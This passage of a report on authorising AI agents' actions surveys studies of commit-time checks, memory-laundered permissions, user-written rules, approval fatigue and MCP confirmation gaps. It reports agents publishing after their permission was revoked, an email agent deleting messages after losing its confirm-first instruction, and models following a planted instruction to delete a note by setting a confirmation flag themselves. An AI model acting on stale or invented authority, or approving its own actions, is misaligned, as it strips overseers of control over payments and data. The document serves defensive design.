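The protection also blocked some harmless changes. In a larger set of runs, it allowed 62 changes and refused 69. Edits to fields the agent had not read caused 16 of the refusals, because the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket. A company could tie approvals to particular fields instead, but someone would have to decide which fields matter.

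#### Publishing code with OpenHands

OpenHands is an open platform for coding agents. In this experiment, its agents fixed two old bugs in a software library, ran the tests and published the result. They had permission to publish to production, which customers use, and separate permission for staging, a trial environment. In some runs, the owner revoked the production permission after the agent had read it, without telling the agent.

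When the release service checked only that the code and its destination were unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs where their permission had been revoked. Their code passed its tests every time. CommitGate blocked all of these publications, while all 12 runs with a valid permission succeeded. After the refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. The release instructions had told them to use staging if they lost the production permission, so the result doesn't show whether they would think of an alternative themselves, only that they could follow a stated one. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when their permission wasn't revoked.

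### The delay and the proofs

CommitGate's first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program checking the same evidence. The whole process, including the temporary permit, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond on average.

Simultaneous work is a bigger problem. When sixteen workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version of the record and left the other fifteen with outdated premises. If a company treated its whole budget record as a premise, each purchase would invalidate every approval still waiting to use that budget. The company could avoid this by keeping a running total with reserved amounts.

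Santos-Grueiro also proved, with a computer checking each step, that every effect in the model has a valid bundle when it commits and that a temporary permit works only once. The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- every protected effect passes through the component that checks it
- the final check and the effect happen in one indivisible step
- the policy lists every fact that matters
- the services that issue evidence are honest, never reuse a bundle's identifier, and record the version that was current when someone gave the approval
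- when two services take part, their clocks agree to within a known margin

They concern a mathematical model, and nobody has proved that the Python programs behave like it. In one set of tests with separate services, the premise named the version the agent had observed instead of one taken from the approval record, so the last part of the fourth assumption did not hold there.

The assumption about the policy is probably the hardest to satisfy. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested a similar design on a collection of attacks from another project. The design allowed all 700 harmless cases and correctly handled the changes it was built to detect. But it permitted invalid effects on 25% of the full collection, because those attacks broke requirements its check did not include.

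### Reauthorising an agent as conditions change

Commit-time authorisation checks whether one effect satisfies a given policy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) addresses the earlier step of keeping the agent's overall authority up to date while it works. Its approach extends usage control, which lets a system end a permission during use if conditions change.

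In Shajari's system, an agent's authority depends on evidence that it can be trusted with a task, such as test results. That evidence can remain genuine but stop applying when conditions change. For instance, tests of a trading agent in calm markets are weak evidence of how it will behave during a crash. When the market changes, the system reassesses the evidence and may lower the agent's trading limit, even though nobody has edited the policy or the agent. It may restore authority later, but never beyond the ceiling the principal set.

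Each change in the agent's authority advances a number called the epoch, and every authorised action carries the epoch in which it received permission. Suppose an order gets permission in epoch 41 and waits in a queue. The agent's limit then falls, which begins epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the enforcement point refuses it because the epochs differ, and the agent must get permission again under the new limit. Shajari points out that the security organisation OWASP describes a procurement failure in similar circumstances, where a user's spending limit falls after an agent gets permission for a purchase, and the purchase goes ahead on the old permission.

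An epoch is simple to check, but it may be too broad. If the procurement agent lost its permission to buy furniture, a new epoch would also delay its software renewal. Santos-Grueiro found a similar problem when services used one counter for all changes. The protected paths refused all nine harmless cases in which the change was irrelevant to the proposed action, but allowed all nine when the evidence covered only the facts relevant to that action. Renewing an unaffected permission could be quick and automatic, so the overhead depends on how often authority changes.

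Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading, where a local gateway refused outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. Conditions could still change between the gateway's check and the trade, so a stricter guarantee would again need the two to happen together.

### Permissions that exist only in the agent's memory

All these checks require a correct record of what people have permitted. An agent that works for weeks cannot keep every message in its context, so its harness often has a model condense them into a memory, which may become the agent's only record of its permissions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) mentions an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. In February 2026 that instruction was lost when the harness condensed the conversation, and the agent deleted more than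 two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review.

A summary can also add permissions. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes memories that keep a statement but drop who made it. A remark by the agent or a line from a tool can then appear to come from the user.

#### How the study worked

Cerruti and colleagues built a benchmark of 36 invented histories from procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Each history contains grants, changes and withdrawals of approval among ordinary messages, and none involves an attacker. One model, the writer, turns the history into a memory. Another, the executor, receives only that memory and a request, and decides whether to act, ask for approval or decline. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the amount, so that only one is authorised. A hidden program determines the right answer from the genuine grants.

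The study used seven writers and two executors. Some memories were free text and others were structured records with fields for the vendor, limit and dates. The writer either received the whole history at once or updated its memory as each block of messages arrived, without access to earlier blocks. The table shows how often the executors carried out unauthorised requests, averaged over the three fields.

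| Form of memory | Written once from the full history | Updated block by block |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Structured records | 0.8% | 27.7% |

Updating was the main source of trouble, because a writer that records something wrongly never sees the original message again. With structured records, the rate was 26.6% in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.9% in finance. The structure did not make the memory more accurate, but it let the researchers compare each record with the genuine grants. When a record wrongly permitted a request, the executors carried it out in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the record with a correct one and changed nothing else, the executors did so in 1 of 390 trials. A more careful executor would have helped little, because its only evidence was a record that permitted the action.

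#### A larger limit and an invented approval

In one procurement history, the current grant let a buyer purchase computing and storage credits from one vendor for up to 9,500 dollars. According to later messages, a software migration had imported an old figure of 18,000 dollars into the company's business system. None came from the approver, but the writer still changed its record to 18,000 dollars and added managed support to the permitted purchases. The executor then placed two orders outside the grant.

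Many such errors seem to occur because later messages repeat an outdated permission. In generated procurement histories that differed only in how many later messages repeated the old permission, relying on memory led to 0.5% of unauthorised requests being permitted with no repetitions, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four.

An agent can also misread its own log. In another procurement case, the executor correctly referred a 5,700-dollar order for coffee service to a person because nobody had authorised it. The writer read the log entry for that referral and created an active permission for the same buyer, vendor, category and amount. Across the runs where the agents' actions were added to their histories, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agents' own log, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content.

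Feeding the log back also reduced the share of legitimate requests that the agents carried out. After three rounds, that share was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the comparison runs, while the rate of unauthorised actions rose by 2.7 points.

#### Trying to repair the memory

Cerruti and colleagues tried several remedies on the structured records.

| Method | Unauthorised requests carried out, procurement | Authorised requests carried out, procurement | Unauthorised, all fields | Authorised, all fields |
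|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 26.6% | 96.2% | 23.5% | 93.1% |
| Telling the writer to record only what an authorised approver granted | 8.5% | 98.5% | 15.0% | 89.1% |
| Deleting records that cite anyone but an approver | 7.0% | 12.8% | 7.3% | 53.2% |
| Having the writer list changes, and code work out the current permissions | 9.2% | 92.1% | 9.3% | 68.6% |
| Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three blocks | 5.6% | 96.6% | 4.9% | 95.2% |

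The totals for all fields weight each field by its number of requests, so the figure for ordinary updating differs slightly from the simple average above.

The instruction worked well in procurement but nearly doubled unauthorised actions in cybersecurity, from 10.5% to 20.4%. Most of the cybersecurity failures occurred when an officer replaced a whole list of permissions. The writer's update was often too large or badly formatted, so the software rejected it and the old permissions stayed in force. The instruction made badly formatted updates more common, but the study did not establish why.

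Rebuilding did best, but its timing matters. In the longer procurement histories, unauthorised actions fell to 2.5% when the rebuild came last, but the rate was 48.1% when two more updates followed it. Rebuilding also requires the writer to keep rereading a growing history.

#### Reading grants from the original record

Rereading the history is not enough if a model still has to interpret it. In cybersecurity, executors that worked directly from the full history, without any memory, carried out 43 of 128 unauthorised requests. The method that lists changes suggests a better division of work, in which a model extracts grants and withdrawals from messages and code computes the permissions. The code computed the right permissions whenever the researchers supplied a correct list, so the errors came from the model's extraction.

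A company can remove that step by having approvers enter each grant, change and withdrawal in a protected record, which the monitor reads directly. The agent may still use its memory to plan. If it remembers a limit of 18,000 dollars and proposes an order for that amount, the monitor finds a limit of 9,500 dollars in the record and refuses. The imagined approval for coffee fails too, because it isn't in the record. Cerruti and colleagues did not test an agent with a separate monitor like this, but they did replace wrong records with correct ones, and the results are good evidence that the source of the permission is what matters. An agent with a faulty memory would still waste time on proposals the monitor refuses, and if it forgot a permission, it might never propose a purchase the company wanted.

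The company also has to decide which record is authoritative. In the $18,000 case, the wrong figure was in both the business system and the agent's memory, so a monitor that took its limits from the business system would have allowed the order.

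## Who writes the permissions and when a person is asked

A monitor enforces a wrong limit as reliably as a right one, so the protection it provides depends on who wrote the permissions and what they knew at the time. There are four possibilities for the procurement agent.

| Who decides | When | Possible rule | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application's developer | Before the company installs the agent | Never put card numbers in an email | What this company buys |
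| The organisation | When it sets up the agent | No payment above 2,000 dollars | What each team needs this month |
| The user, in advance | Before the task starts | Renew 40 seats with this vendor, once, for at most 500 dollars | What the agent will find during its work |
| The user, at the moment of action | When the agent proposes a call | Make this 480-dollar payment | Anything the prompt leaves out |

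*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives an example of why a developer's rules cannot suit everyone. A rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would frustrate a customer of a specialist travel service. It would also let the agent disclose the details of someone who never wants to share them.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions. Six accept rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from the user's request or other context. Predicting the rules saves the user work, but a model's prediction then determines what the user has permitted.

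They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that these tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls. Some of the other agents appeared to let a model review actions, with little explanation of how it decided.

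### What people chose when they wrote the rules

Writing rules in advance should lead to fewer questions and fewer mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, which included sorting email and getting to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

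One group of participants decided on every action. For another, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

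| | Decided on every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Needed actions went ahead in 94.1% of cases for the people who decided on every action and 96.9% for the group with the model. The rate was also high for the people who wrote rules, whose "never" rules blocked only 11 of 385 needed actions.

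The protection was weak mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked.

#### The result for spending

For spending money, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask". This was sensible because the day included a 35-dollar airport ride that the user had requested, as well as 12 dollars of travel insurance and a 25-dollar lounge pass that nobody had requested. The "never" setting would have blocked the ride, while "allow" would have led the agent to buy all three.

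When prompted, however, 19 of the 31 (61%) approved the insurance, and the same number approved the lounge pass. Among the people who decided on every action, 35% approved the insurance and 32% approved the pass.

Users approved these purchases at the moment of action, whereas Fowler never approved Operator's purchase of the eggs. But the result suggests that an agent can often get permission for something outside its task just by asking. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve an action that they had said before the simulation the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, and the study can't distinguish them from people who clicked without thinking.

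Participants did not have their own money at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. The study also does not establish why people who wrote rules approved more, because they were prompted only about the actions their rules referred to them. People recruited at the end of the study were all added to the rule-writing group, although the result was similar among those recruited earlier.

The four categories were also broad. A rule allowing up to 40 dollars for the airport ride would have separated the ride from the insurance. The study recommends testing narrower rules like this, and the grant for the software renewal already has this form.

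### The look-or-ask standard

An agent may also need to ask about something the user clearly requested. Suppose a user tells a travel agent program to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which implies that there is exactly one. If there are two, the agent has permission to cancel a reservation but does not know which one.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for these cases, based on the linguistic theory of presupposition, which concerns what a speaker takes for granted. An action is licensed if every assumption behind it meets one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

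- **Settled:** the agent's observations show that the assumption is true, as when a complete search returns one reservation.
- **Resolved:** the agent has asked, and the user has chosen a reservation or authorised the action as it stands.
- **Disclosed:** the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

In symbols:

Licensed(a) ⇔ for every φ in Π(u): σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q_a ∩ V_a, or φ ∈ D_a

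Here Π(u) is the set of assumptions behind the instruction *u*, and σ is the set of situations consistent with what the agent has observed. The expression σ ⊆ φ means that the assumption φ holds in all those situations. Q_a contains the assumptions the agent has asked about, V_a those the user has settled in favour of the action, and D_a those the agent has disclosed in time.

#### What the tests found

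Zhao and colleagues gave agents 16 kinds of task, each ending in an irreversible action, and varied what the search tool returned. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Matching records | What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
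| Two | The first, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first, and a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% |

One earlier model was not tested with the note. The newest models were careful whenever the tool's output showed that there might be another record, but otherwise they acted nearly as often as when only one record existed.

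Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup available to any agent gives the same results whether there is one record or two, the agent is equally likely to act without asking in both cases. A stricter prompt can make it ask more often, but it will then also ask when there is only one record.

The earlier models were less likely to change a record when the user made a false claim about it than when the user made no claim. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete a folder and say it is empty when its record shows one item. Among the 27 models that reliably acted when the claim was true, the agents deleted or changed the record in 28% of runs with a false claim and 67% of runs with no claim.

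To test more realistic harm, Zhao and colleagues added customers with the same name and postcode to a retail benchmark. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models in about a fifth. A revised tool required the user's street and returned an account only if it matched. This prevented the error as long as the user knew the street and gave it truthfully, and the agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode.

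The procurement agent faces the same danger if a search of the supplier file returns the old reseller but not the current vendor. The company should make the search return both.

#### Whether disclosure afterwards is enough for a payment

Telling the manager afterwards does not meet the standard for most payments, because only the vendor can return the money. Even with a guaranteed refund, the company cannot use the money in the meantime, and a manager on holiday may not read the message before the refund period ends.

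Companies also cannot rely on agents to disclose what they have seen. When Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier models that an action was reversible and gave them a tool to undo it, several models that had held back acted more often. Twelve models acted in some runs after seeing a count of two records, and 11 of them told the user about the other record in at most half of those runs. A company that relies on disclosure should have the payment software send the notice.

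The standard also starts from an action the user has requested, and Zhao and colleagues did not test assumptions about authority. If the agent bought the annual plan and immediately told the manager she could cancel it, she would still not have permitted the purchase. Disclosure is better suited to small doubts within a grant, such as a choice between two equally priced editions in an order the company can cancel for free. For anything larger, the monitor should hold the payment until the manager answers.

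### Why neither the server nor the application asks

Under MCP, either the application or the server can ask the user to confirm a tool call. The application can ask before it sends the call, and the server can ask through "elicitation", a question that the application passes on to the user. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it does not require either program to enforce this. It also does not specify what a server should do when the application cannot pass on the server's question.

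Yao and colleagues read the source code of servers from a sample of 1,000 repositories. They also read the source code of 41 open-source programs that connect to servers (25 applications and 16 software development kits, which programmers use to build agents). They counted a tool as destructive if it could delete or overwrite data irreversibly, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

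The researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82 to 95). Of the 41 programs, 32 have no approval step by default: 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 development kits. When the researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications, nobody had to approve the call in 60.7% of the pairs. Adding seven closed-source applications, which they assessed from documentation, lowered the figure to 47.5%.

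Servers and client applications often rely on each other to ask the user for confirmation. The developers of one mapping server turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server asks for confirmation before deleting a database, but skips this step if the application does not support elicitation, which passes the server's question to the user. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that ask for confirmation through elicitation by default. When the application cannot pass on the question, 38 of them block the action, 30 carry it out anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation flag instead.

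#### Why a flag set by the model does not count

A confirmation flag is an argument such as "confirm=true" that the server requires before it acts. The model writes the arguments, so it can set the flag without asking anyone. The flag is therefore only a claim by the agent, as a stated purpose is.

Yao and colleagues tested this by planting an instruction to delete a note called "tax records 2025". In some runs on a server that required the flag, the planted text did not mention it. The models attempted the deletion 169 times in those runs, and in 127 cases they set the flag and deleted the note. On the same server, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never attempted the planted deletion. But for the deletion the user had requested, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation.

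All five models were inexpensive, so stronger models may follow the planted instruction less often, but they would still be able to set the flag. A payment monitor should accept an approval only from a channel that the model cannot write to, such as a screen where the manager signs in.

The shares of pairs describe default settings, not how often people use each combination, and a company can turn on approval in many of these programs. If every application showed users the servers' elicitation requests, the share of unapproved pairs would fall only from 60.7% to 56.7%, because most destructive tools never use elicitation.

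If servers refused whenever they could not request approval, they would block 71% of the pairs, including some in which the user had already approved the call in the application. Yao and colleagues suggest letting applications declare that they obtain approval. The server would have to trust that declaration, so a company is better off requesting approval through its own monitor.

### Frequent prompts and approval fatigue

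More prompts help only if people consider them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

The same report describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

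The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. The fall in the refusal rate is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, because that setting did not change during a session.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own care, so the true share who read carefully may be lower.

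Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, where an attacker could hide a malicious action among hundreds of routine ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

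#### Prompts that leave out what matters

A permission prompt may not give even a careful user the information needed to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script may look routine, although the script can contain any code.

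According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the proposed action may not contain the information a person needs to decide whether to approve it. A request to approve a 300-dollar order of office chairs looks harmless if it does not mention the 300-dollar toner order the agent placed an hour earlier.

### The cost of broad standing permission

Many people avoid the prompts by giving the agent broad permission. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

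Users who approve more actions automatically may still supervise the agent in other ways. The *Singapore Consensus* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents intervened while the agent was working. Interruptions are less useful for payments, which are harder to undo than changes to code.

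A narrow standing permission can be safer than frequent prompts. If the manager lets the agent spend up to 500 dollars a month with two suppliers, the company can lose at most 500 dollars a month this way, even if nobody reviews the purchases. If she must approve every payment but there is no spending limit, one careless approval could cost the company 4,800 dollars.

Someone still has to write the narrow permission, and the study of user-written rules suggests that people often put off such decisions. Software could propose a rule after the manager has approved several similar payments, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. The proposed rule should therefore name a specific supplier and limit, and take effect only if the manager confirms it.

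#### Automated review instead of prompts

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to block risky actions and lets the rest proceed. It blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. It still let 116 through, and Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

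This is good evidence for using a classifier to catch dangerous commands, but a classifier may miss a payment like the annual plan, which is harmless except that the company did not agree to it. The company could run the classifier alongside the fixed limit and use it only to add refusals.

#### When to ask the manager

Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones, though plans may also simply need more changes.

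For the software renewal, the manager can make the main decision when she writes the grant. The agent then needs to ask her only about something outside the grant, such as the annual plan. Its request should show the payee, the full amount, the length of the contract, the money already spent and whether a refund is possible.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an approach. If the manager rejects the annual plan because she expects the team to shrink, she should be able to rule out annual plans until further notice. Otherwise the agent may propose the same plan next month, and she will have to read another prompt.
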